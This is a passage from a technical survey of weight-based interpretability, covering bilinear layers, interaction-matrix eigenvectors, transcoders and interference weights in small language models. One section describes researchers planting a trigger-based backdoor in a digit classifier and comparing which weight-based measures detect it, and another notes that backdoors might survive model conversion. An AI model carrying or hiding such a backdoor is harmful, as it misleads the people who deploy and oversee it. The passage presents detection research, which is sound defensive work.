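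Singular value decomposition doesn't help with this layer either. It can return at most two directions, because the layer has two units. Those directions must be perpendicular, but no two of the features are. The two singular values are also equal (both √1.5, about 1.22), so every perpendicular pair of directions in the plane is equally valid.

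## 2023 to 2025: bilinear layers, whose weights can be read exactly for any target

In the MLP layers of a standard transformer, a reader never gets as far as asking which weights are interference, because the nonlinearity stops anyone from multiplying through the layer at all. Lee Sharkey suggested changing the layer in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* (2023). Most current language models use gated layers, in which each hidden unit computes two weighted sums of the input, passes one of them through a nonlinearity and multiplies the results. A bilinear layer is a gated layer without the nonlinearity:

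g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx)

W and V are matrices of hidden weights, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. u now stands for a target's head weights. If w_a and v_a are the two lists of weights into unit a, the unit's activation is (w_a · x)(v_a · x). Each factor is linear in the input but their product is quadratic, so the layer can learn functions that no linear model can.

### From hidden units to pairs of inputs

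Multiplying out the two brackets gives one term, w_ai v_aj x_i x_j, for every pair of inputs i and j. The target adds up the units with its head weights, so the whole calculation becomes

y = xᵀQx,  with  Q = u₁ w₁v₁ᵀ + u₂ w₂v₂ᵀ + …

Here w_a v_aᵀ is the table with w_ai v_aj in row i and column j. Pearce and colleagues call Q an interaction matrix. Its entry Q_ij is the amount that each unit of the product x_i x_j contributes to the target, and it is the same for every input. The hidden units no longer appear in the formula, just as they don't appear in v_t W for a linear network.

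Q still contains some redundancy. Because x_i x_j equals x_j x_i, only the sum Q_ij + Q_ji affects the prediction, and the reader can replace both entries with their average. The result is a symmetric matrix, and every symmetric matrix has a set of perpendicular directions q₁, q₂, … of length one (eigenvectors), each with a number λ (its eigenvalue), such that

y = λ₁(q₁ · x)² + λ₂(q₂ · x)² + …

Each term measures how well the input matches one direction and squares the result. A match raises the target if the direction's eigenvalue is positive and lowers it if the eigenvalue is negative. There are no cross terms, so a reader can consider the directions one at a time.

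For example, suppose a layer has two inputs and two hidden units. Unit 1 computes x₁x₂, and unit 2 computes (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂). Target A is twice unit 1, and target B is unit 2. For A, the formula gives a matrix whose only nonzero entry is a 2 in the first row and second column. Averaging this matrix with its transpose replaces the 2 with two off-diagonal entries of 1. For B, the formula gives a matrix whose rows are both (1, −1), and the same averaging sets the off-diagonal entries to zero.

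| Target | Interaction matrix | Positive eigenvalue, eigenvector | Negative eigenvalue, eigenvector |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | [[0, 1], [1, 0]] | 1, (0.71, 0.71) | −1, (0.71, −0.71) |
| B | [[1, 0], [0, −1]] | 1, (1, 0) | −1, (0, 1) |
| A − B | [[−1, 1], [1, 1]] | 1.41, (0.38, 0.92) | −1.41, (0.92, −0.38) |

The eigenvectors of A are the sum and the difference of the inputs. A is high when the inputs have the same sign and low when they have opposite signs. The eigenvectors of B are the individual inputs, so B rises with the size of x₁ and falls with the size of x₂, whatever their signs. The last row explains why the network scores A above B on some inputs and below it on others. *Bilinear Decomposition* (2024), a summary by Pearce's team, points out that subtracting one target's matrix from another's gives the matrix of their difference. The eigenvectors of the difference matrix have to be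 computed separately, and here they match neither A's nor B's.

Different hidden weights can produce the same Q. For example, a layer whose units compute (x₁ + x₂)² and (x₁ − x₂)², with head weights of ½ and −½, also computes target A and has the same interaction matrix. More generally, two bilinear layers compute the same function exactly when their symmetric matrices agree, as Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*. Rescaling or reordering the units without changing the function therefore cannot change the reading.

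### What is different from a linear model

Q is as exact as a table of regression coefficients, but much larger. For an image of 784 pixels, a linear model has 784 coefficients per target, while a symmetric interaction matrix has 307,720 distinct entries. The eigenvectors help only if a few of them account for most of the prediction.

Each entry also describes a pair of inputs, so no single entry gives the effect of changing one input alone. In the example, raising x₁ by one changes A by 2x₂, which is 6 when x₂ is 3 and −6 when x₂ is −3. Because every term is quadratic, the layer gives the same output for an input and its negative.

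Biases relax this restriction. With a constant input of 1 added, some of the pairs consist of the constant and an ordinary input, and the entries in Q for those pairs act as linear coefficients. Pearce and colleagues left biases out of most of their experiments because this did not hurt accuracy. They also found that training often fails to use the extra freedom.

The network multiplies the input by an eigenvector, so the eigenvector is a filter in Haufe and colleagues' sense. A picture of the eigenvector therefore shows what the network computes from an image, and may not show what is typical of the class.

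### Digits and clothing

Pearce and colleagues trained small classifiers with one bilinear layer on images of handwritten digits (MNIST) and clothing (Fashion-MNIST). They computed an interaction matrix for each class, found its eigenvectors and displayed them as images. For most digits, the strongest positive eigenvector looks like a characteristic stroke or the whole digit. For a 5, the first two positive eigenvectors respond to the horizontal stroke at the top, in slightly different positions, and the next two to the lower part. The negative ones are harder to interpret but generally respond to strokes that a 5 should not have, such as an upward curve at the top right. For clothing, the eigenvectors show important edges, such as those of the gap between trouser legs.

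Only a small fraction of the eigenvalues were large enough to matter. Keeping just a handful of eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01%. The strongest eigenvectors were also similar across networks trained from different random weights, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). Few of the readings described so far include such a comparison.

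The same eigenvectors can explain individual predictions. One badly drawn 5 matched the positive eigenvectors of 5, 6 and 8 about equally well. The network classified it correctly because the negative eigenvectors lowered the scores for 6 and 8 more than the score for 5.

Networks trained without precautions against overfitting had eigenvectors with large weights on isolated pixels near the edge, where digits rarely reach. Adding random noise to the training images removed most of these spots and made the eigenvectors look more like digits. To check that the spots mattered, Pearce and colleagues built a mask by hand from an eigenvector, using only edge pixels that are active in fewer than 1% of images. Adding the mask to test images pushed the network towards the wrong digit more effectively than adding the same values randomly rearranged. The researchers did not need to run the network to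 design the mask, so they had used the weights to predict its behavior on inputs unlike the training data.

They also tested the method on a puzzle with a known answer. In 2023, Stephen Casper had challenged other researchers to work out the rule a network used to label digits "true" or "false". The rule was to answer "true" if the image resembled one particular picture of a 1 or the negative of that picture. Earlier solvers had needed the original data and a hint. Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network on the same task, subtracted the matrix for "false" from the one for "true", and found one large positive eigenvalue. Its eigenvector reproduced the picture of the 1 and was enough to do the task. Two weaker eigenvectors seemed to reflect slight overfitting.

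The success has limited generality. The solution was already public, and the method does not work on Casper's original network. The rule also suits the method unusually well, since a squared match is large for both a picture and its negative, so one eigenvector can express the whole rule. However, the network needed biases to learn how much resemblance was enough.

### Negation in a small language model

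Inside a language model, a bilinear layer's inputs and outputs are coordinates of the residual stream, which have no meaning on their own. Pearce and colleagues therefore used sparse autoencoders, separately trained networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a long list. With one autoencoder before the layer and another after it, they could treat each output feature as a target and write its interaction matrix in terms of pairs of input features.

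The main example comes from a six-layer model with about 33 million weights, trained on simple children's stories. One output feature, active on words such as "not" and "never", raises the scores of positive words such as "good". Its strongest interactions pair a feature for negation with features that favour negative words such as "bad". Neither kind has much effect when paired with itself, so both must be present. If the text so far makes "bad" likely and the current word is "not", the layer pushes the prediction towards "good".

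The interaction matrix has one large positive eigenvalue, 0.62, and one large negative one, −0.66. The product of two nearly perpendicular directions should produce such a pair, like the eigenvalues 1 and −1 of target A. An approximation using only these two eigenvectors correlated with the feature's activation at 0.66, or 0.76 on inputs where the feature was active. Two directions out of 512 capture much of the feature's behaviour, though a correlation of 0.66 leaves more than half of the variation unexplained. Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked this circuit.

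Their broader survey covered three models, the largest with 335 million weights. For most features, an approximation from two eigenvectors had a correlation above 0.75 with the feature, again counting only inputs where the feature was active. But the result depends heavily on the autoencoder. In a test with a longer list of features, training the autoencoder sixteen times as long raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, although the reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15. The matrix Q is computed from the weights alone, but interpreting it requires features learned from data, and a poor set of features makes the same weights look much more complicated.

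Eigenvectors also have to be perpendicular, unlike features in superposition. Pearce and colleagues expect this to cause trouble for targets that depend on many directions at once. A related objection to keeping only a few directions, raised in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025), is that a network's representations usually spread over all available dimensions. The paper proposes using quadratic functions of the activations as features instead.

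### Several layers

Stacking bilinear layers raises the degree of the polynomial. Two layers can multiply four inputs together and three can multiply eight, so a full table of coefficients for three layers with 256 inputs would have about 2 × 10¹⁹ entries, too many to write down. *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to simplify the network without building that table.

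Their algorithm exploits the freedom to insert a matrix and its inverse between two layers, the same freedom that makes the hidden weights of a linear network ambiguous:

1. Starting at the input, rewrite each layer so that its outputs correspond to perpendicular directions of equal length, and move whatever is left over into the next layer.
2. Starting at the output, work out how much each direction in a hidden layer contributes to the function that the whole network computes.
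3. Remove the directions that contribute least.

The second step takes all the later layers into account. Dooms and colleagues compared the algorithm with a separate singular value decomposition of each layer, using a three-layer network that reads house numbers in photographs. By their measure of how many directions carry weight, the separate decompositions gave 83 to 229 per layer, while the algorithm gave 2 to 13. They could remove about 70% of the directions with no loss of accuracy and about 90% with a small loss.

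The first two layers were also almost linear. About 90% of their strength came from interactions with the constant input, which amount to adding up the other inputs with fixed weights. Dooms and colleagues could therefore compute the eigenvectors for each digit in the third layer and trace them back to the pixels as if the earlier layers were linear. This produced a recognizable picture of each digit.

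But this means that the network used its depth very little, and the accuracies point the same way:

| House numbers, test accuracy | 1 layer | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear layers | 83.8% | 84.2% | 85.4% | 86.5% |
| ReLU layers | 85.7% | 86.4% | 87.3% | 88.0% |

A linear model gets only 23%, so the task needs a nonlinear network, but adding two more bilinear layers to the first raises accuracy by just 1.6 points. Dooms and colleagues describe the two designs as equally accurate, though the bilinear networks are 1.5 to 2.2 points behind at every depth. They acknowledge that deeper models may contain complicated interactions across layers that are harder to interpret. The memory the algorithm needs also grows with the cube of the layer width, from about 17 million numbers at a width of 256 to 69 billion at 4,096.

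### Comparing one target across networks

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues used the same kind of algebra to test whether two networks compute the same function. For a single bilinear layer, the simplest version of their measure multiplies two interaction matrices entry by entry, adds up the products and divides by the lengths of both matrices. In the example, targets A and B have a similarity of 0, while A and A − B have a similarity of 0.71. The version they use equals the average agreement between two networks over inputs drawn from a normal distribution, but it requires no actual inputs. A layer-by-layer algorithm extends it to deep networks.

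Because each target has its own slice of the weights, we can limit the comparison to one output. The team trained a network on house numbers, adding digits to the training set one at a time, then removing the 9 and later putting it back. For the output "9", the measure separated the stages that included a 9 from those that did not, though all ten outputs shared the same hidden layer.

They then planted a backdoor by training the network to answer "9" whenever a small black diamond appeared in the corner of the image. The trigger worked 96% of the time, and accuracy on ordinary images gave no sign of it. To see which measures would reveal the change, they compared versions of the network saved before and after the attack. A higher number in the table means a sharper separation between the two groups:

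| What they compared | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on ordinary images | 0.09 |
| Outputs on images with the trigger | 0.62 |
| Weight matrices, entry by entry | 0.15 |
| The whole function, from the weights | 0.24 |
| The function for "9" only, from the weights | 0.43 |

Only the second row does better than the reading for "9", and it requires knowing the trigger. This supports the earlier argument that weights can reveal behaviour that no available input sets off. However, the test needs a clean version of the network for comparison, which the buyer of a finished network usually lacks. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues also say they have shown more thoroughly that the measure can detect a change than that it can find the components responsible. Since random inputs rarely look like photographs, a difference that matters only for realistic images could have little effect on the score.

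They also applied the measure to a language model, a transformer with two attention layers. Softmax would have prevented the calculation, so they replaced it with the product of two attention patterns, which keeps the model a polynomial. The measure divided 101 saved versions of the model into distinct phases of training that other measures did not clearly separate. Identifying these phases is still far from explaining why the model predicts a particular word, and researchers have not yet interpreted such a model even at the size of the smallest GPT-2.

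### The cost of a readable layer

People will train bilinear networks only if they perform about as well as the alternatives. Pearce and colleagues compared small language models trained on the children's stories, and Abohwo and Mosen (2025), in *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function*, compared small image classifiers. SwiGLU is the gated layer in many current language models:

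| Test | Bilinear | Gate with ReLU | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, same amount of data (loss, lower is better) | 1.337 | 1.332 | 1.321 |
| Stories, same training time (loss) | 1.337 | 1.337 | 1.336 |
| Digits (accuracy) | 97.8% | 97.7% | 97.8% |
| Clothing (accuracy) | 84.6% | 84.2% | 86.8% |

Bilinear layers have only a small disadvantage when data are plentiful. On the stories, SwiGLU reached the bilinear model's final loss with 6% fewer passes through the data, but each pass took longer. *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant* (Riggs, 2026) found practically no difference between the two kinds of layer in language models with about 500 million weights. When Riggs also replaced softmax attention with polynomial attention, the model needed about 4% more data. He estimates that the true figure is anywhere from 15% worse to 10% better, because the polynomial attention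 had more weights and less optimized code than softmax, and because better versions of it probably exist. The polynomial versions did much worse in his first experiments, which used smaller models. He thinks this was because the other settings had been tuned for softmax. All the models in these comparisons were far smaller than leading commercial ones.

Abohwo and Mosen tried to close the gap with a new nonlinearity for the gate. It raised accuracy on clothing to 86.2%, and the network's most important eigenvectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 to those of a bilinear network. But with a nonlinearity in the layer, xᵀQx is no longer the layer's output. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), a survey, states that no exact table of this kind exists for layers with a nonlinear activation. Reading the eigenvectors of such a layer is therefore an approximation that leaves out the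 nonlinearity, as Olden's connection weights did, though the approximation is probably closer here.

The language models in use still have a nonlinearity in their gates, as the survey also notes. Pearce and colleagues removed it from a trained model with relatively little further training, although the survey concludes that anyone who wants a bilinear layer must train a model from scratch. The nonlinearity in SwiGLU is z × sigmoid(βz), where sigmoid is the S-shaped logistic function and β is usually 1. At β = 0 the sigmoid is always ½, so the gate becomes linear and the layer bilinear. They took TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion weights already trained on 3 trillion tokens, and lowered β gradually to zero over 120 million tokens of further training. After another 280 million tokens, its loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy with the same extra training and an unchanged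 gate, and the gap was still shrinking.

The conversion makes exact readings possible for a model that someone else has trained, but they apply only to the converted model. Two models with nearly the same loss can compute a given target differently, as Rudin argued about simple models that imitate black boxes. A backdoor might also disappear or change form during the conversion, so finding none in the converted model would not show that the original has none.

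## 2024 to 2026: weights between learned features, and why large ones can mislead

A transcoder is a much wider layer that imitates one of a model's MLP layers using units that are easier to interpret. Unlike converting a model to bilinear layers, this doesn't change the model. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) turned the idea, which other researchers had already suggested, into a method for reading weights.

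A transcoder is itself an MLP with one hidden layer, whose units researchers call features. If x is the input to the original layer, k_i the list of weights into feature i and v_i the list of weights out of it, then

h_i = ReLU(k_i · x + b_i)  and  output = h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + … + c

where b_i and c are biases. Training minimizes

(squared difference between the transcoder's output and the layer's output) + λ × (h₁ + h₂ + …)

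The first term trains the transcoder to imitate the layer. The second penalizes feature activity, so only a few of the many features are active on any one token. A larger λ gives fewer active features but a worse imitation.

Sparse autoencoders, which Pearce and colleagues placed before and after their bilinear layers, also produce features of this kind. But an autoencoder only rewrites the activations at one point in the network. If the layer between two autoencoders is an ordinary MLP, the earlier features affect the later ones through all of its units, each with its own nonlinearity, so the strength of a connection changes from input to input. Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of an analyst who finds that a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature on one input. The analyst still does not know whether English surnames would have done the same, or whether Polish surnames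 always do.

Dunefsky and colleagues compared transcoders with autoencoders by taking 50 random features from each in a model with 410 million weights. They looked at the texts that activated each feature most, without knowing which method the feature came from, and could interpret 41 of the transcoder's features and 38 of the autoencoder's. In three models with 120 million to 1.4 billion weights, replacing an MLP layer with a transcoder damaged the predictions no more than an autoencoder with equally few active features did. The comparison may slightly favour transcoders, because the team tuned the learning rate on them.

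It is less clear how much transcoders improve on the layer's own units. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues that many transcoder features are essentially the layer's original units. It also describes features that are most active on the token "red" and whose weights are close to combinations of a few original units' weights. Each of those units responds to several things, so the transcoder does seem to have separated out a concept here, though the paper calls the evidence weak.

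### From feature to feature and from feature to target

Because earlier layers add their outputs to the residual stream, the summed input of a later feature j contains a separate term for each earlier feature i:

contribution of i to j = h_i × (v_i · k_j)

The product in brackets is a virtual weight, V_ij. It stays fixed once the transcoders are trained, and only h_i depends on the input. Golimblevskaia and colleagues also separate the fixed weight from the input-dependent term.

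As with the units of an ordinary MLP layer, feature i adds h_i × (u_t · v_i) directly to the score of target t, and token a adds e_a · k_j directly to the summed input of feature j. Dunefsky and colleagues call the list of a feature's token effects across the whole vocabulary its de-embedding. The top tokens for one feature near the start of GPT-2 small were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which are pieces of European, mainly Polish, surnames.

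A feature can also affect a later token through an attention head. The head's matrix B then goes between v_i and k_j, and the result is multiplied by the attention share. Dunefsky and colleagues take the shares as given, so their method can show what a head passes on but not why the head attended to that position.

The researchers tested the method by trying to identify nine features without seeing any text. They could use the weights and see which features were active on a hidden text and how strongly. For one feature, the contributions at the current position came from features whose de-embeddings were semicolons. Those at earlier positions came from features for years, surnames and an opening bracket. The researchers guessed that the feature marks semicolons inside citations. When they looked at the texts, they found examples such as "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)". Because they guessed before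 seeing the texts, they could not adjust their answer to fit them. But they used activations on particular inputs to decide where to look, so they did not rely on the weights alone.

Another experiment examined a set of targets, the two-digit endings that could follow "The war lasted from 1737 to 17". GPT-2 small gives higher scores to endings above 37, and earlier researchers had traced much of this behaviour to one MLP layer. In that layer's transcoder, Dunefsky and colleagues found features that respond to years in a certain range, raise the scores of later years and lower those of earlier ones. They tested all 100 possible starting years, keeping only the features whose activations varied most and setting the rest to zero. Keeping up to 23 features preserved the behaviour better than keeping the same number of the layer's own units. Adding the 24th feature, which raised the scores of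 all years about equally, made the result much worse. Even the complete transcoder did not quite match the original layer.

### Why overlapping features force unwanted connections

A table of all the virtual weights would describe how the features interact on every input, not just on one prompt. But it would also contain many connections that serve no purpose. In the earlier example of three features in a layer of two units, every pair of features had a connection of −0.5, although each target should have depended on only one feature.

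A short calculation shows why this is unavoidable. Suppose a network should pass each of n features unchanged through a layer with d dimensions. The ideal table of virtual weights has ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. But the table is the product of an n × d matrix and a d × n matrix, so if its diagonal entries are all 1, the squares of all its entries must add up to at least n²/d. The diagonal contributes n, so the unwanted connections must contribute at least n²/d − n. With 100 features in 20 dimensions, that is at least 500 − 100 = 400 spread over 9,900 entries, which gives them a typical size of about 0.2. Finding better features does not help, because the calculation already assumes the right ones.

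Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, trained a network with these dimensions to reproduce its input. Each feature was present 2% of the time. The network computes ReLU(WᵀWx + b), so the virtual weights are the entries of U = WᵀW. They give two definitions of interference. The first is the actual weight minus the ideal weight, which is the weight the network would have with enough room for every feature. Under the second, a weight is interference if removing it lowers the loss or leaves it unchanged. The definitions can disagree. If the ideal weight is 1 and the actual weight is 0.8, the interference is −0.2 under the first definition, but the whole weight is real under the second because removing it would raise the loss.

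They then trained a second copy from different random weights. The useful weights were clearly positive in both copies, but the interference weights in one copy were unrelated to those in the other. Retraining can therefore help distinguish useful weights from interference weights, at least if researchers can match the features of the two networks. This is easy in a toy model, where the features are known.

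In that network, the useful weights were mostly larger than the interference weights. To produce a harder case, Olah and colleagues gave a network 128 features, 16 dimensions and a more complicated function to compute, with its own table of intended connections. In this network, the useful and interference weights overlapped in size, as they seem to in language models, so no size cutoff could separate them.

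Engineers can reconstruct a signal with few nonzero values from a small number of measurements. Recovering the intended weights in the same way requires the network to compress its weights linearly, and Olah and colleagues give an example where it would not. Suppose two features should both be doubled, and the network stores them in opposite directions along a single dimension. One weight of 2 doubles both, so it is not the sum of two separate weights. Olah and colleagues present all of this as informal, low-confidence work, comparable to results a colleague might show at a lab meeting.

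Overlap can also be helpful. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) points out that if two features tend to occur together, each is evidence for the other. A network can then arrange them so that their overlap reinforces the signal, and a connection between them may be useful even if neither causes the other. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) treats how to separate intended connections from interference as an open question, including for methods that split the weight matrices into parts.

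### Weighting connections by how often features are active together

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (*Circuit Tracing*, 2025) had encountered the problem in much larger models. They trained transcoders with up to 10 million features on an 18-layer language model and up to 30 million on the commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each feature reads from one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The virtual weight from feature i to feature j is therefore the sum of i's outgoing weights for every layer before j, multiplied by k_j.

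One feature in the 18-layer model raises the scores of game names. Its largest virtual weights mostly connect it to features that are hard to interpret or have no clear relation to games. For 1,000 other features, Ameisen and colleagues checked which connections could have mattered on about 150 million tokens of text. Even among the largest positive weights, those beyond the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion connected features that were never active together. They call this suggestive but not conclusive, because the connections might still matter in rare texts.

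They tried to filter out the interference by multiplying each virtual weight by a measure of how active its two features are together. The simpler version is expected residual attribution (ERA), which Dunefsky and colleagues had also computed:

ERA_ij = V_ij × E[h_i · 1(h_j > 0)]

E means the average over all tokens, and 1(h_j > 0) is 1 when feature j is active and 0 otherwise. ERA is the average amount that i contributes to j, counting only tokens where j is active. Weak activations are often hard to interpret, so the second version, target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA), gives more weight to tokens where j is strongly active:

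TWERA_ij = V_ij × E[h_i h_j] / E[h_j]

If two features are never active together, both formulas give zero, even for a virtual weight of 2. If the virtual weight is only 0.1, but feature j is active on 1% of tokens, always at strength 1, and feature i is at strength 5 on all of those tokens, then ERA is 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 and TWERA is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5.

When Ameisen and colleagues ranked the game feature's connections by TWERA, many more of them made sense. A connection to a feature for ultimate frisbee stayed near the top, and many unrelated ones disappeared. But some extremely small virtual weights also had high TWERA scores, so the formula changes which connections look important instead of only removing the accidental ones. Golimblevskaia and colleagues object that the scores depend on the dataset, which makes TWERA less reliable as a weight-based method.

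Both formulas also miss inhibition. If feature i always switches feature j off, the two are never active together, so their connection scores zero even though it matters. Ameisen's team found, for example, that features for well-known people and things in Claude 3.5 Haiku suppress the features for declining to answer. A reader needs those negative weights to explain why the model answers a question.

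The team had more success when it narrowed the subject. For addition problems with two numbers below 100, it kept only the features active on at least ten of the 10,000 possible problems. Most of the remaining virtual weights were interpretable. For example, features for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 feed a feature for sums ending in 5. The weights also explain why the model needs such intermediate features. A feature combines its inputs linearly, so if the two numbers contribute separately, its total input for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 together equals its total for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. A feature that is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, whose sums are 5, must therefore also be active for at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, whose sums are 4 and 6.

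Narrowing the subject is a reasonable way to read a circuit that someone already suspects, but it requires choosing the inputs in advance. All these readings also describe the transcoder rather than the original model. When features replaced every MLP layer, the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on only half of a set of moderately difficult test cases. Ameisen and colleagues warn that even a perfect match on ordinary text would not prove that the two models work the same way.

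The toy model allowed a fairer test of the formulas because its right answer is known. Olah and colleagues tested how well four measures pick out the weights whose removal raises the loss by more than 0.0001: raw size, two scores based on average contributions, and a count of how often a weight has any effect. The results looked much better when the team counted each weight by how much it reduces the loss, which suggests that the measures mostly miss minor connections. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) later used the same toy model to test a ranking learned by removing many weights at once, since weights can interact. This ranking separated the interference better than the other methods tested, and removing the lowest-ranked weights made the loss lower than the complete network's.

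### A one-layer transformer with 331 million virtual weights

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, looked for interference in a trained transformer small enough that they could measure it directly. The model has one attention layer with four heads, followed by an MLP layer of 1,024 units. It has a 256-dimensional residual stream, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and about 2.9 million weights. It has no biases or normalization, so matrices can be multiplied through it without approximation. A transcoder with 4,096 features replaces the MLP layer.

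Every virtual weight in the expanded model belongs to one of six families. An input is either one of the 4,096 tokens or one of the 1,024 positions in the text, and a target is a possible next token:

| Connection | Number of virtual weights |
|---|---|
| Input to target, directly | 20,971,520 |
| Input to feature, directly | 20,971,520 |
| Feature to target | 16,777,216 |
| Input to target, through one of four heads | 83,886,080 |
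| Input to feature, through one of four heads | 83,886,080 |
| Pair of inputs to attention score, in one of four heads | 104,857,600 |
| Total | 331,350,016 |

These weights, plus a correction for the transcoder's errors, reproduce the original model's predictions exactly. But they outnumber the model's own weights by more than a hundred to one.

In one of the team's examples, the model correctly predicts the token "E" after "IN" in ACETYLCHOLINE, a neurotransmitter whose name appears in capitals in the training text. Three routes contribute to the score of each possible next token: the direct path from the input, the attention layer and the MLP layer. The direct path scores "Mrs" highest, the attention layer "ely" and the MLP layer "ATION". "E" gets the highest overall score because it is the only token that scores fairly high on all three.

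The largest direct weight from the token "IN" is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. This weight does not reflect something the model learned about language, although a reader who sorted the weights by size would think it did. Turner and colleagues needed to measure what a weight does to the predictions to show this.

### Measuring what a weight does

They use two measures. Effectiveness is how much a weight changes the predicted probabilities, whether for better or worse:

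effectiveness = ½ E[Var_p(a)]

Here a lists the amounts that the weight adds to the scores of all possible next tokens, and p lists the probabilities that the model gives those tokens. Var_p(a) is the variance of those amounts when each token counts in proportion to its probability. The formula approximates the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the model's predictions differ with and without the weight. If the weight adds the same amount to every score, the variance is zero, as it should be, because the probabilities don't change.

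For a weight w that leads straight to target j, the formula becomes

effectiveness = ½ w² E[s² p_j (1 − p_j)]

where s is the activation at the start of the connection. Suppose a weight of 2 comes from a token that makes up 1% of the text. If the model gives the target a probability of 0.5 after that token, the effectiveness is ½ × 4 × 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.005. If the probability is 0.0001, because other paths lower the target's score, the effectiveness is about 0.000002. The two weights are the same size, but the second has hardly any effect.

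Unlike the size of a virtual weight, effectiveness also stays the same when a ReLU feature's incoming and outgoing weights are rescaled without changing the transcoder's output.

Helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when somebody removes the weight. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and its unit is the nat. For a weight straight to target j, removal changes the loss at one position by

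ln(1 − p_j(1 − e^(−sw))) + sw if j is the correct token

and by the logarithm alone if it is not. When w is positive, the logarithm is negative, since removing the weight takes probability away from j and gives it to the other tokens. "utions" is never the correct token after "IN", so the second term never applies, and removing the weight improves the prediction every time. Turner and colleagues believe this is the first interference weight that anybody has demonstrated in a trained transformer by its effect on the training loss.

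The weight from "IN" to "utions" is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". When the team sorted the weights from "IN" by effectiveness instead of size, "utions" dropped out of the top, "T" came first and "E" came second. "T" follows "IN" more often than "E" does.

### When the largest weights are informative

Large weights are sometimes trustworthy. One of the transcoder's features responds to Chinese text. Its largest weights lead to the East Asian full stop and to the first bytes of Chinese characters, which the tokenizer often splits into several tokens. Its most negative weights lower the scores of pieces of European words such as "fran". Sorting by effectiveness instead of by size hardly changes the list. A reader could not tell from the weights alone that the largest ones are trustworthy for this feature but not for the token "IN".

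Sorting by effectiveness is also only a partial fix. Another feature responds to the ends of words in European languages, especially French, but its largest weights lead to tokens in Arabic script. Sorting moves those weights down the list, but some harmful weights remain among the helpful ones near the top.

A third feature is active on line breaks in computer code, mostly within repeated declarations. Its weights misleadingly suggest that it responds to particular places in a document, because the largest positive incoming weights come from positions in the text and the weight from the line-break token is small. But positions also reach the feature through attention, and this contribution nearly cancels the direct one. What remains is roughly constant and is at most about 30% of the amount required to activate the feature.

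The most effective weights are negative ones from other kinds of white space, and they led the team to a better explanation. Attention provides the information that the surrounding text is code, both at line breaks and at other white space. The negative weights then keep the feature from activating on anything but a line break. The older connection-weight method would have found the cancellation if somebody had added up both paths, but it would not have shown that inhibition was the part that mattered.

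The team also measured the helpfulness of 1,111 weights from across the range of effectiveness. The least effective weights had almost no influence on the loss. Helpful and harmful weights were mixed in the middle of the range, but only helpful ones appeared at the top. In each of the six families, the most effective helpful weight was at least about ten times as effective as any harmful one. Raw size separated helpful weights from harmful ones much less well than effectiveness did.

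### What is left after removing the interference

If most virtual weights are interference, removing them might leave a table short enough to read. Turner and colleagues removed weights in order, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on text that the model had not seen:

| Virtual weights kept | Approximate number | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
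| 30% | 99 million | 0.011 |
| 15% | 50 million | 0.070 |

The complete model has a loss of 3.38, and giving every token equal probability results in a loss of 8.32, so the first 70% of the weights contribute very little. Removing the smallest weights first does much more damage at every level. But 50 million weights is still about 17 times as many as the original transformer has. At 1%, where the two counts are roughly equal, the predictions are much worse.

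A better measure of importance might allow more pruning. Helpfulness is the most direct measure, but it takes too much computation to calculate for every weight, so the team estimated it for a random sample of 7,765. On average, 47.6% of these weights helped. Many of the effects were tiny, but tens of percent of the weights still had a helpful effect that the data could distinguish from zero. In a model with a single layer, that amounts to tens of millions of helpful weights.

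The result is less discouraging if a reader can accept losing some of the weights' helpful effects. From the sum of the positive effects in the sample, the team estimates that 2.43% of all virtual weights would account for 90% of the total and 13.6% for 99%. The 2.43% is about 8 million weights, nearly three times the size of the original model, which might be acceptable if each weight had a clear meaning. But the estimate adds up effects measured one at a time, and removing hundreds of millions of weights together could do more or less damage than that sum suggests.

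Turner and colleagues conclude that a better score for individual weights is unlikely to help much. They attribute the problem to the basis, which is the set of tokens, positions and features between which they measure connections. The same calculation can require many weights in one basis and few in another. For example, if 200 tokens that end a word all raise the scores of the same 500 tokens that begin one, a table of individual tokens has 100,000 entries for this rule, while a table with one feature for each group has only one. The transcoder could also be better, since several of its features respond to unrelated things, and the four attention heads probably each do several jobs.

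This diagnosis is plausible, but the study did not test it by finding a better basis. The study does show that badly learned features are not the only cause of the trouble, because the weight from "IN" to "utions" connects one token directly to another, with no transcoder between them.

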